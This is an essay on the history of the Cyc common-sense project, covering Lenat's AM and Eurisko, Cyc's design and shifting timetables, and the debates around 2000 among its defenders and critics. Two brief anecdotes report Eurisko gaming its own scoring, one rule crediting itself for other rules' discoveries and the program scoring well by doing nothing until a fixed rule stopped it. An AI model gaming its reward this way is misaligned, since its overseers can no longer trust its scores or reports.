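# What Cyc's first fifteen years were taken to show about building general intelligence by hand

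## What Cyc was and what it had promised by 2000

Cyc (pronounced "psych", from "encyclopedia") is a computer system that stores common sense and reasons with it. Common sense means the everyday knowledge that a writer assumes every reader has, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved it to a new company, Cycorp, in 1995. His staff wrote the knowledge by hand, one logical statement at a time.

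By 2000 Cyc had taken hundreds of person-years of work but had not produced general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across domains that the designers did not prepare for. It was easily the best-known attempt to give a machine common sense by hand, so anyone who proposed around then to build a thinking machine with a small team had to say what they thought had gone wrong with Cyc, or why they agreed with Lenat that nothing had.

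### AM and Eurisko

Cyc grew out of two of Lenat's earlier programs. AM, the Automated Mathematician, was his doctoral project at Stanford in the 1970s. It started with 78 mathematical concepts and 243 rules of thumb, according to Hiltzik's *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Los Angeles Times, 2001). The program kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for interest on a scale from 0 to 1,000, then took the highest-scoring task and applied whichever rules fitted. If a concept turned out to have very few examples, one rule added a task to look for a looser version of it. Another rule looked for the inverse of anything interesting, which is how AM got from multiplication to division. In this way it arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above two is the sum of two primes), all of which mathematicians already knew.

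AM then stopped making discoveries, returned to simple arithmetic, and halted with a message that no remaining task scored above 200. When Lenat added more rules by hand, it found a few more results and stalled again. He thought this happened because each rule could lead to only so many discoveries, and AM had no way of making new rules.

Lenat began Eurisko in the later 1970s to try to fix this. It had rules that could score and rewrite its own rules of thumb. It became famous through a war game in which players designed fleets of spaceships under a long rule book and a fixed budget. In 1981 Lenat won the national tournament with a fleet that Eurisko had arrived at over many nights of simulated battles. The fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, but a new fleet won in 1982, and they told Lenat they would cancel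 the event if he came back a third time. However, Lenat had been weeding out bad rules every morning, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40 percent.

Letting Eurisko edit its own rules also produced odd results. One rule it generated rose almost to the top score. Lenat found that the rule only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule discovered something valuable.

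Eurisko eventually stopped producing new ideas too, because its rules for making rules were exhausted, as AM's rules had been. Lenat told Stanford Magazine he had learned from this that computers that don't know a lot can't learn a lot. He thought people keep having ideas because they can borrow from everything else they know, while AM and Eurisko had almost nothing to borrow from. A doctor, for example, can think about an infection as if it were an invading army.

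### How Cyc works

Cyc has two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores all the statements, and an inference engine, which is the program that derives answers from them. Each statement, whether a fact or a rule, is called an assertion. Examples in *CYC* (Lenat 1995) include that you have to be awake to eat, that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. People don't normally publish such things or tell them to other adults, who already know them.

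Cyc's staff write assertions in CycL, a logical language that Lenat's group designed. It has terms for individual things (France), for kinds of thing (trees) and for relations (being someone's mother). It also has functions that build new terms from existing ones, so staff don't need a separate term for liquid nitrogen when the store already contains "nitrogen" and "liquid form of".

A small example shows how an answer comes out. The article that set out the project, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, takes up a pair of sentences that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had suggested: Napoleon died on St. Helena; Wellington was saddened. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, although neither sentence mentions it. In a simplified CycL, with made-up names for the relations, the knowledge needed looks something like this:

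```
(implies (reactsTo ?PERSON ?EVENT) (awareOf ?PERSON ?EVENT))
(implies (awareOf ?PERSON ?EVENT) (aliveAfter ?PERSON ?EVENT))
(reactsTo Wellington DeathOfNapoleon)
```

The words with question marks are blanks that the engine can fill in. The top line means that whoever reacts to an event is aware of it, the middle line that whoever is aware of an event is alive after it, and the bottom line that Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death. Now someone asks whether Wellington was alive after Napoleon died:

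1. The engine searches for that statement in the store and does not find it.
2. It looks for a rule that ends in a statement of that form, and finds the one about awareness and being alive. With the blanks filled in, this rule will give the answer if Wellington was aware of Napoleon's death.
3. That is not in the store either, but the rule about reacting ends in it, and what this rule requires is that Wellington reacted to the death.
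4. That statement is in the store, so the answer is yes. The engine can print the chain of steps as its reasons.

Nobody would expect Wellington to have heard if Napoleon's barber had died. To explain why he would have heard of Napoleon's death, Lenat and his co-authors also had to write down that news about famous people spreads, that old enemies take an interest in each other, and that European countries had been in regular communication for centuries.

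Most of Cyc's assertions hold only by default. For example, you normally can't see a person's heart, but you can during heart surgery. Early versions of Cyc handled exceptions by giving each assertion a number for how certain it was, which became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Lenat replaced the numbers with a system of argument. The engine collects the reasons for and against a conclusion and compares them, sometimes using assertions about other assertions, such as that one is less likely than another.

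Cyc needed a different device to handle contradictions. It has to store both that Dracula was a vampire and that vampires do not exist. If it kept all its assertions together, the engine could derive a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a contradiction lets you prove anything. So Cyc divides its assertions into bundles called microtheories, each for a particular context. A microtheory has to be internally consistent but can contradict other microtheories. The assertion that Dracula was a vampire goes into one for the fiction, and the assertion that vampires do not exist goes into one for the physical world.

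A microtheory also carries assumptions, so its assertions do not have to state them. The assertion about seeing noses belongs to a context in which there is light and people have working eyes. A context of total darkness can contain the assertion that you cannot see anything. To use an assertion in another context, Cyc has to add any assumptions the two contexts do not share as conditions. In the dark context, the assertion about noses would carry the condition "if there is light". By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of these contexts, including ones for weddings, camping trips, driving, supermarket shopping and company personnel departments.

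The inference engine can be slow because each step of a proof may involve a great many rules, and each rule can call for several more. Lenat's group therefore added special-purpose modules that answer common types of question by a shortcut. For a question about kinds, for instance, a module can climb the stored hierarchy from surgeon to doctor to person instead of constructing a general proof. Cyc had about 20 such modules around 1990 and eventually more than a thousand. The group also gave up on completeness, so the engine may fail to find an answer that follows from the stored assertions.

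Lenat's first intended use for Cyc was to rescue expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgment in one narrow field. His stock example, in a talk titled *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, was Mycin, a medical program that could tell types of meningitis apart better than most doctors. If a user asked for help with a broken bicycle, Mycin would still respond with the type of meningitis the user probably had.

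The 1985 article describes a subtler case. An expert gives a diagnostic program the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "do you have this symptom?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. The words in the rule are only labels to the program. But suppose the expert also tells Cyc that asking a patient something is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communication, and the general entry for communication says that to succeed, the listener has to understand and the speaker has to want to get the message across. The entry for remembering requires that the memory be accurate. Cyc negates each of these conditions to get a list of exceptions that the expert never entered: the patient misunderstood the question, lied, or misremembered.

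### The plan and its dates

The plan had three stages. First, people would enter knowledge by hand, which Lenat compared to priming a pump, until the program had enough to understand ordinary English. It would then learn by reading, with less and less help. Once it had caught up with what people know, it would do research. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a description of this last stage as "conducting autonomous scientific experiments".

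In 1985 Lenat and his co-authors proposed to work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, which they thought came in roughly 400 kinds. They would carefully encode one article of each kind themselves. Between 1988 and 1993 a staff of 10 to 50 people would encode the rest by finding the most similar article already in the store, copying it and editing the differences. The article on pewter, for example, could become the one on Britannia metal with a few changes. Lenat and his co-authors estimated the labour at about 150 person-years, at one paragraph per person per day. They expected products to follow in the mid to late 1990s, including "knowledge utilities akin to electric utilities" and "autonomous design-discovery engines". In this plan, machine reading was mainly a fallback. If hand entry fell behind, a language program might be able to take in some of the remaining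 articles.

In 1985, Cyc was a small store of frames, which are forms with labelled slots, each describing one concept. The first article the team tried was a three-sentence entry on coke, the fuel left after heating coal without air. They easily entered its colour and hardness into slots. Then they wrote down the entry's unstated assumptions: that if you split a piece of coke, each half is a piece of coke; that harder substances tend to be less porous; and that nobody would make coke unless it was worth more than what went into it. At this point, every new article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles, the number would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles.

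They soon dropped the encyclopedia as a source because the knowledge that mattered was what it left unstated. By 1990 Lenat and his technical director, Ramanathan Guha, reported that Cyc had about a million assertions and some 50,000 concepts. In their midterm report that year, they described the project as on schedule to switch from hand entry to reading around 1995. In 1991 the journalist Paul Wallich put the break-even point at roughly ten million facts, which Lenat optimistically estimated Cyc would reach in 1994 or 1995.

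Around the same time, the group rebuilt the system. Frames can easily express that coke is grey, but they are awkward for saying that Austin lies between Dallas and San Antonio, which relates three things at once, or that one country believes another wanted a certain man to win the Nobel Peace Prize. Guha led the conversion from frames to logical assertions and added the microtheories, according to *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996), a guide for internet newsgroups that David Whitten had last revised in September 1995. The rebuilding undid some of the earlier entry work, which probably partly explains why the headline count was about the same five years later.

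In November 1995 Lenat reported that a person-century of effort had produced about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written assertions, which he called axioms. He wrote that Cyc was moving toward the point where it could support learning from language, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. He did not say when Cyc would begin doing research.

Lenat also gave a history of the plan that does not quite match the 1985 article. In the 1995 version, he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had set out to write a million axioms by hand, with reading and machine learning to take over from the mid-1990s. The 1985 article gives no target in axioms, and Wallich's threshold was ten times higher. Lenat may well have had a million in mind from early on, but that was also about the number of axioms Cyc had when he wrote the 1995 account.

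Lenat never claimed that Cyc was likely to succeed. He wrote in 1995 that he and Shepherd had started out knowing they had little chance of success, and the profile *Doug Lenat* opens with his remark that anyone who gets a 2 to 10 percent chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it. He was confident about the schedule, though. By the dates he gave in 1990, Cyc should have been doing much of its own learning well before 2000.

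### Cyc in 2000 and 2001

Hiltzik visited Cycorp in 2001, and his report is the fullest account of the project at the time of the debate. The knowledge base held more than 1.4 million assertions. The work had taken an estimated 500 person-years and $50 million, with funding from the Defense Department, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, among others. Backers in the MCC years had included Apple, Kodak, Digital Equipment and Microsoft. MCC's own funding was meant to last ten years, but Whitten records that the consortium made it last another year, to the end of 1995.

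Cycorp had 65 staff, about 20 of them philosophers. One of them, the metaphysician Charles Klein, had answered an advertisement for "ontological engineers" in the periodical Jobs for Philosophers. He spent his days typing in assertions about concepts such as belief and answering the program's requests for clarification. Hand entry was therefore still going on about six years after the date Lenat and Guha had set for the changeover. Lenat called the project "a 20-year detour", which, taken literally, would have ended in 2004.

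Cycorp planned to make money from Cyc. Its chief executive, Dwight Lodge, wanted the company to be the Intel of intelligent software, with Cyc inside other companies' programs. Cycorp was about to release a product for finding security holes in computer networks and another for answering questions in English. It was also about to give away roughly a twentieth of the knowledge base under the name OpenCyc.

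The assertion counts are less reliable than they look. Whitten's guide put the knowledge base at about 400,000 "significant" assertions in September 1995, two months before Lenat published his figure of a million. Lenat himself reasonably called the exact number a red herring. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations. A single assertion that different occupations rarely overlap replaces a huge number of separate ones such as "surgeons are rarely masons", but a team that wanted an impressive total could have entered all of those instead. A knowledge base can therefore improve without its count rising. This makes progress harder for outsiders to judge, because the count was nearly the only measure of it that Lenat's group published regularly.

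The project continued for decades after the debate ended. According to an estimate in Tsai's post, Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

### Two meanings of "by hand"

Cyc did not become intelligent, but that alone does not show that nobody can build an intelligence by hand. The broader claim can mean two different things, and much of the argument around 2000 depended on which one people meant.

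Building intelligence by hand can mean entering knowledge by hand, with people writing facts and rules into a system one by one. It can also mean designing the architecture by hand, with programmers designing the mechanisms of a mind, whatever the source of its knowledge. In Cyc, the assertion about noses is hand-entered knowledge, while the procedure the engine uses to weigh arguments for and against a conclusion is part of the architecture.

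A program can rely on a carefully designed procedure while containing little hand-written knowledge. A chess program that searches millions of positions may contain only a page or two of chess knowledge. In a neural network, people choose the layout and the rule for adjusting the connections, and training on examples sets their strengths. AM and Eurisko combined the two approaches. Lenat wrote their starting rules and hoped that a well-designed process of discovery would build on them.

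Cyc was overwhelmingly a bet on hand-entered knowledge. One assumption in the 1985 article was that the field had for years understood enough about representation and inference, and that nobody had done the work. Lenat's group later replaced the representation language, the treatment of uncertainty and the handling of context, which counts against that assumption. But they made those repairs along the way, and by Lenat's account most of the effort still went into writing down knowledge. So if Cyc failed, its failure counts most directly against the idea that you can get to general intelligence by typing in what people know. Whether it also counts against the idea that a small group of programmers could design a mind that gathers its own knowledge depends on why Cyc failed.

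### Who was arguing about it

Academic AI researchers had argued over Cyc since the 1980s. Around 2000, the people who found the debate urgent were mostly outside universities. Many of them read the Extropians mailing list, an email forum where programmers, philosophers and futurists had discussed machine intelligence, nanotechnology and life extension since the early 1990s. Some were trying to build general intelligence themselves. Ben Goertzel had a company called Webmind in New York, and Peter Voss started one called Adaptive A.I. in California in 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the list, co-founded a non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000.

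Yudkowsky aimed to build what he called a seed AI, which would start from a modest level and understand and improve its own design. The programmers would only have to write a mind good enough at programming to make itself slightly better, not one as capable as a human's. The improved version would then make the next improvement, and the process would repeat. This plan needs very little hand-entered knowledge but a great deal of hand-designed architecture. Eurisko was an obvious precursor. It rewrote its own rules but eventually stopped making progress, and its author concluded from the experience that he needed to spend the next couple of decades writing down common sense.

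## Lenat's reading: the knowledge was missing and the work was on course

Lenat did not accept that Cyc had failed. He thought earlier programs had stopped learning because they knew too little, and that Cyc was gaining the missing knowledge about as fast as people could type it in.

### Why knowledge had to come before learning

His argument starts from the idea that people mostly learn things close to what they already know, often by analogy. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, gave two questions as examples: is there a military version of vaccination, and is there a medical version of propaganda? Only someone who already knows something about both medicine and war can ask these. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he calculated that a program that knows nine things can pair them in 36 ways. Probably none of those pairs will give a new and useful analogy. By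 the same formula, a person who knows a million things has about 500 billion pairs to try.

A machine that knows little will therefore learn slowly. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, made this case at length in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies because it is too small, and too far from the trees, to start a blaze. They thought the two programs probably had enough methods but too little knowledge to use them on.

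The obvious way out is to let the machine read. Lenat's objection was that reading takes the same knowledge the machine is missing, and his 1995 article illustrates this with three puzzles:

- In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. Change "feared" to "advocated" and it means the demonstrators. The grammar is identical, so the reader must be using what they know about police and demonstrators.
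- If the box is in the pen, the pen is an enclosure for animals. If the pen is in the box, it is for writing. You need to know roughly how big these things are.
- Mary pours water into a kettle, the kettle whistles, and she pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so a translator has to choose a word for cold water the first time and hot water the second. Nothing in the English mentions temperature.

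Lenat thought that a few facts about kettles or pens made such cases trivial, and that statistics about which words occur together could not settle them. He was plainly right about the facts, but his claim about statistics was a prediction about methods that hardly anyone had yet tried on a large scale.

Lenat made the same point to journalists using HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which wakes up, wishes Dr. Chandra good morning and announces that it is ready for its first lesson. In Clive Thompson's *The Know-It-All Machine* (2001), Lenat points out that HAL must already have had a great many lessons, because it knows what a morning is, that people address doctors by title and surname, and that people greet each other.

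A machine needs knowledge before it can read, but it has to read, or learn in some other way, to get that knowledge. Lenat's solution was to have people write the first part of the knowledge by hand.

Lenat and Feigenbaum answered the objection that babies learn very well despite starting out knowing nothing. They argued that evolution has shaped a newborn's brain to learn the simple facts worth learning, and that newborns' vision already picks out edges, shapes and motion. Two years later Lenat allowed that engineers could in principle identify every instinct and predisposition that people are born with, build a machine with the same ones, give it a body, and let it bump into walls and go to kindergarten. He described this as one of two routes to a large store of common sense and chose the other.

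This concession matters because you can agree that learning depends on what you already know and still deny that anyone has to type the knowledge in. Lenat's argument also required typing to be quicker than the alternatives, and in 1987 he and Feigenbaum claimed this only for the 1980s. Someone who wanted to build a different kind of machine in 2000 could have accepted nearly all of his argument and disputed only that typing was still the quickest way.

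### Knowledge above method

Lenat and Feigenbaum's more general thesis, which they called the Knowledge Principle, is that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task, and only secondarily because of how it reasons.

Their best evidence was Dendral, a Stanford program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, geometry alone allowed about 43 million arrangements. Rules for how many bonds each atom can form cut this to about 15 million. Chemists' rules of thumb for reading mass spectrometry measurements cut it to 1.3 million, and some first principles of chemistry to 1.1 million. The team then added rules for nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, which left one candidate, and none of these steps required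 a better search method.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought expert systems had repeated this result in field after field. Mycin used the same simple method as in the Wellington example, starting from the question and working backwards through the rules. For many useful jobs, between 50 and 1,000 rules were enough for competence.

They pushed the thesis further with their "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis, claiming that intelligence needs no sophisticated control mechanism that researchers have yet to discover. In their view, strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge, so people can write them down and add them to the store. If that is true, anyone seeking general intelligence through a new architecture is working on the wrong problem. Guha and Lenat were still making the point in 1993, when they joked that the field was twiddling with "empty AIR", short for architecture, implementation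 and representation.

But Dendral covered only chemistry, and Lenat wanted a machine that could cope with surprises. So he and Feigenbaum added the Breadth Hypothesis, that people in an unfamiliar situation fall back on more general knowledge or borrow from a distant field. An engineer with a strange faulty circuit might think about water leaking from pipes, try turning it off and on, or hit it. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, most people can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through. An expert system for scheduling factory work can't work this out, because its builders included only what scheduling normally requires.

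The evidence for breadth was much weaker than the evidence for specific knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged. They called the support for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming, for the Breadth Hypothesis strong, and for their plan of hand entry, then reading, then discovery only moderate. I think the gap was wider than they suggested. Dendral's builders could ask chemists for rules that chemists used every day, and could check each answer. Common sense has no such experts, and nobody can list the situations in which it will be needed. Dendral's success is therefore decent evidence that knowledge can replace search in a narrow field, but we can't infer from it how much knowledge a program would need to handle every subject.

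### How the targets moved

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that an adult knows about a million concepts. They based this partly on the encyclopedia (30,000 articles at 30 concepts each) and partly on the MIT researcher Marvin Minsky's suggestion that people store about four new items an hour until they grow up. They thought a machine would need perhaps 20 to 50 percent of these concepts, and expected the work to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. By 2001 Cyc had used an estimated $50 million, as forecast, but also 500 person-years and nearly 17 years, and it still did not do most of its own learning.

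Lenat's 1989 forecast was bolder. He reported about half a million entries and expected about 5 million by the middle of 1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that size, he thought, it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly by itself from online texts. He jokingly dated the changeover to September 1, 1994, and expected other researchers to consider him a machine-learning researcher again in the later 1990s.

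Cyc still had only 1.4 million assertions in 2001. In 1995, Lenat gave the original target as a million axioms, about a fiftieth of his 1989 threshold. The comparison is rough because the team had rebuilt the system in between and an "entry" may not equal an "axiom".

By 2001 Lenat had restated the timetable too. He told Thompson that in 1983 he had expected the project to take twenty years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. Twenty years matches the 1987 plan's decade of hand entry plus its decade of learning by reading. But on that plan, Cyc should have been well into the reading by 2001. Lenat instead drew Thompson a curve that rose gently from 1985 to 2000, while his staff entered knowledge by hand, and then rose steeply as the public joined in through OpenCyc. He hoped for 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007.

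This changed the plan itself as well as the schedule. The machine was originally supposed to take over from people once they had typed in enough knowledge, but now the next step was to find more people.

This certainly counts against Lenat's forecasts. It counts less against his underlying argument, because he and Feigenbaum had always said that the only way to find out how much knowledge was enough was to build the system and see. That argument can survive any amount of disappointment, though, because if Cyc isn't learning, its builders can always say it doesn't know enough yet. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had insisted that AI programs should be experiments that could prove their builders wrong. By 1993 Guha and Lenat were describing Cyc as an engineering effort, rather than an experiment whose only purpose was to test a hypothesis.

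### What Lenat claimed for Cyc

Lenat made his case to a wider public in "From 2001 to 2001: Common Sense and the Mind of HAL", a chapter in *HAL's Legacy*, edited by David Stork (1997). The chapter includes a story about the program Eurisko that helps explain why he came to want a machine with some common sense. Eurisko had changed its own rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and it then scored well by doing nothing all night. Lenat had to add a rule against this that the program could not change.

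Lenat was still making ambitious claims for Cyc in 2001. He told Hiltzik that it had short-range and long-range goals and was aware of itself, although it did not care about things in the way people do. He also said that a person working with a system like Cyc would be superhuman in the way that people with writing are superhuman compared with people without it. He was already describing the purpose of AI as mental amplification in the mid-1980s, so this was not a retreat from the idea of a machine that does its own research.

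Lenat also had an answer to worries about HAL. He said HAL killed its crew because it had been instructed never to lie and also to lie about the mission, and nobody had told it that killing is worse than lying. Cycorp, he said, had told Cyc this. Even if Cyc contained that assertion, it is unclear how it would affect what a machine did. An inference engine can derive that killing is worse than lying even if nothing in the system makes it choose lying over killing.

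Lenat and his staff showed visitors smaller demonstrations. When an engineer mentioned anthrax, Cyc asked whether he meant the bacterium, the disease or the heavy metal band. When someone requested a picture of people relaxing, it found a photograph of men holding surfboards. Robert Bradbury described a more impressive case in a March 2000 message to the Extropians list, headed *Re: AI done here cheap*. The case came from a talk Lenat had given at a conference called Contact. Cyc had answered a question about a war in the Middle East and the effect of blockades on oil shipments. The question had apparently stumped the experts at an agency Lenat would not name.

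Bradbury was impressed, and thought the answer came from combining a very wide store of facts with longer chains of logic than people can usually manage. But he noticed that Lenat never told the audience how often Cyc fell short of human conclusions. The complaint is right, because a speaker who picks the example can make almost any system look good, and nobody can ask an unnamed agency for other examples.

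Lenat also saw support for his view in other people's slow progress. He told IT World Canada, in its look back at 2001, that computers understood speech not much better than in 1972, despite much faster machines, and he blamed their lack of common sense.

### Admirers with reservations

Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas and had once advised Cyc, supported the project's aim but disagreed with parts of its technical approach. He told Hiltzik that a knowledge base covering all of common sense was an absolutely critical goal, and he gave Lenat a lot of credit for having the guts to try.

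Minsky's remark to Hiltzik was warmer, but it is weaker evidence because it was about Lenat rather than Cyc. He named Lenat as one of five people he could count on to understand a new idea of his and see what was wrong with it. Minsky did share much of Lenat's outlook. Bradbury heard both men speak at Contact and reported that they agreed on the need to think very hard about representation and rules of thumb, and that neither expected robot dogs or machines with facial expressions to advance the field.

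The same split appears in Stephen Wolfram's much later tribute, *Remembering Doug Lenat* (2023). Wolfram agreed wholeheartedly that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but he then asked how to encode it and how to use it, questions Lenat had hoped were mostly settled.

### Hanson's defence

The fullest defence from anyone near the Extropians came from the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI. In the discussion that Bradbury joined in 2000, the writer Damien Broderick called Hanson the only formal AI expert on the list. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc. Hanson found it odd to hold both opinions. He argued that if Lenat had built the best such system, people should take seriously Lenat's conclusion from it that architecture is overrated and that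 AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

Hanson accepted that people could object to many of Lenat's choices, including the reliance on logic, the frequent rebuilding, the secrecy, and the emphasis on answering questions rather than acting. He replied that any project of this size would attract such complaints, and that none of the choices was obviously a serious mistake. Cyc held such a small fraction of common sense that he saw little reason in it for optimism about human-level AI soon. But if architecture mattered less than Yudkowsky supposed, a small team with a clever design was less likely to race ahead of everyone else.

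He then predicted that even if some other architecture proved better, a serious AI project would want to import Cyc's contents and translate them into its own format, because no other source came close in size, scope and integration.

One reader answered that no large independent project had ever done so. Another thought this was only because nobody had got far enough to need Cyc. A third objected that a string of symbols is knowledge only for a system that can use it, which seems to me the best objection. Hundreds of books have helped people become strong amateurs at the board game Go, yet programmers who could read all of them had not written a program that played at that level. Hanson responded that Cyc's contents are far more orderly than ordinary prose, so machines should be able to use Cyc well before they can use human writing.

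Cycorp offered OpenCyc for free and a larger version to researchers, but few people in AI outside the company built on either, and Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017. The company may be partly responsible, since Yuxi Liu, in a history of the project, argues that its secrecy and insularity made matters worse. But OpenCyc had been free to download for well over a decade. Today's language models did eventually acquire broad knowledge, mostly from ordinary human writing, which Hanson had expected to be the harder source.

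## The skeptics' reading: common sense cannot be written in by hand

The reader who answered Hanson with the Go books was making an old complaint: philosophers and AI researchers had argued since before Cyc existed that a list of sentences is the wrong thing to build common sense from. Their arguments rule out different things, though people often lump them together. If the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was right, no program that works from written facts will ever have common sense. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected only to treating logic as a model of thinking.

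Most of these arguments also don't rely on Cyc's record. Several appeared before there was much of a record, and they use Cyc as an example of the mistake rather than as evidence that the approach is mistaken.

### Common sense as a skill

Dreyfus had been criticising symbolic AI since 1965. He turned to Cyc because a television series had cut interviews with him and Lenat into a kind of debate, and he thought he had come across badly. On the programme, Lenat gave Cyc a 60 percent chance of success, far above the 10 to 20 percent he later remembered giving it at the start. Dreyfus (1992) explained in *What Computers Still Can't Do* why he thought the project was doomed.

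His main claim is that everyday understanding consists mostly of know-how, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, rather than facts a person believes. He borrows an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a gift-exchange society, you must answer a gift with something different, after a delay. Handing back an identical object straight away insults the giver. People who grew up there don't work this out from a description of gift-giving, and they don't need the rules as a stranger would. They can see when a gift is called for and roughly what sort.

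Lenat could say that Cyc is such a stranger, so its staff should write the rules down. But the rules never seem to end. *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* gives the example of the rule that people don't want two presents of the same kind, which is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. But someone can have too many marbles, so the exceptions have exceptions. These exceptions are less of a problem for Cyc than they seem, because its assertions hold only by default and its engine can weigh one against another.

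The other, more serious difficulty is that Cyc would have to go beyond the customs it stored. Someone good at giving presents can invent a new kind of present that everyone afterwards recognises as right, and a store of existing customs won't contain it. Lenat wanted Cyc to extend its knowledge by analogy, and he and Feigenbaum offered the rule that if two things have some unexplained similarities, the program should look for more. Dreyfus replied that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways, so a program can't use the rule to decide which comparisons are worth making. He cited the philosopher John Searle on the sentence "Sally is a block of ice". You can list everything people believe about blocks of ice and find nothing that is literally true of Sally. "Unresponsive" doesn't explain the metaphor either, because a bonfire is unresponsive in the same sense as ice.

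Many AI researchers, including Feigenbaum in his argument about tying shoelaces, thought that skilled people still follow rules but have stopped noticing them. Dreyfus compared this to saying that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. In his view, a beginner at chess applies rules about material and control of the centre, but a grandmaster looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. Dreyfus may well be right about grandmasters, but Lenat was trying to build a machine, which could in principle get the same behaviour from rules that people no longer use.

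The most testable part of Dreyfus's case is about how a system finds relevant facts. To understand a remark, a system like Cyc has to classify the situation, search its store for facts that might bear on it, and then work out which of them do. Each new fact makes this search longer. With people, though, relevant things come to mind more easily the more they know about a person or a situation.

Lenat accepted that search programs slow down as they grow. He proposed letting Cyc find distant analogies inefficiently at first, then studying what people know that lets them skip most of the search, and adding that knowledge too. Dreyfus thought this would make matters worse, since rules about which facts to use are just more facts to search. But such rules can still shorten a search, as a library catalogue makes books easier to find even though it adds more text. The dispute is therefore about whether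 Cyc's staff could write good enough rules. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who tried Cyc for two and a half hours, told Hiltzik that it "didn't know what it knew", although Cycorp later said it had fixed the fault.

Dreyfus wrote when Cyc had, by his count, five more years to go, so none of this was an inference from how the project turned out. He predicted that the hope of getting intelligence from explicit facts and rules would very probably be over by the end of the century. Cyc's state in 2000 fits that prediction but doesn't show whether his reason was right. Someone who thought that common sense could be written in by hand, but that there was ten times more of it than Lenat supposed, would have made the same forecast.

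### Meaning and context

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a related objection in 1991, in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopaedia*. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed it directly after a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. Smith complained that they had gone from the broad intuition that intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge to a technical scheme for storing it, and had skipped the questions in between, above all what gives a stored sentence its meaning. In his view, this depends on who is using the sentence, when, and what they are doing. He also thought they were proposing "to accomplish what others spend lives on" in a few years.

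Philip Agre and David Chapman, two researchers at MIT, wrote programs that show what explicit encoding may leave out. The programs played computer games and represented things by their relation to the player. Chapman's example is "the-cup-I-am-drinking-from". Which cup this refers to depends on who is drinking and when. Cyc's assertions, by contrast, are supposed to mean the same thing whoever reads them. You can easily add to Cyc the fact that cups hold liquid, but a machine at a table also has to connect that fact with the object in front of it.

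Lenat's group had a partial answer in microtheories, which let Cyc record that an assertion holds only in a certain context. Microtheories handle many cases, but each one describes its context with more assertions. Something still has to recognise that the machine is in that context, and in Cyc's case the person typing the question usually did this.

Agre and Chapman didn't solve the problem either. Dreyfus, who sympathised with them, noted that the programmer had still decided in advance which features of the game could ever be relevant. A designer who writes a mind's mechanisms by hand but leaves out the facts can still do the most important part of the machine's thinking for it, which is deciding what is relevant.

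Smith was criticising a manifesto, not Cyc's performance, so his objection would apply equally if Cyc had met every deadline.

### Deduction as a model of thinking

McDermott, who taught at Yale, had worked in the logical tradition before he attacked it in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He rejected the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is therefore the proper theory of thinking. Doyle largely agreed with him in one of the published commentaries, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987).

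From any set of beliefs you can validly deduce an enormous number of conclusions, nearly all of them useless. For example, from "it is raining" you can deduce "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese." So an agent has to choose which conclusions to draw, and the choice depends on what it wants and what it expects to gain. Doyle argues that two agents with exactly the same beliefs can therefore be intelligent or stupid, depending on their motivations. If he is right, filling a knowledge base can't be enough. He still favored writing things down, but wanted people to specify an agent's preferences and plans as carefully as its beliefs.

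McDermott's objections did not persuade the logicians. In his 1986 notes, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, John McCarthy called some of McDermott's difficulties real and others imaginary. He was optimistic about logic but allowed that the problems might take a long time to solve. Lenat could reply with his view that strategies for reasoning are just more knowledge to type in, and Cyc already went beyond pure deduction by weighing arguments.

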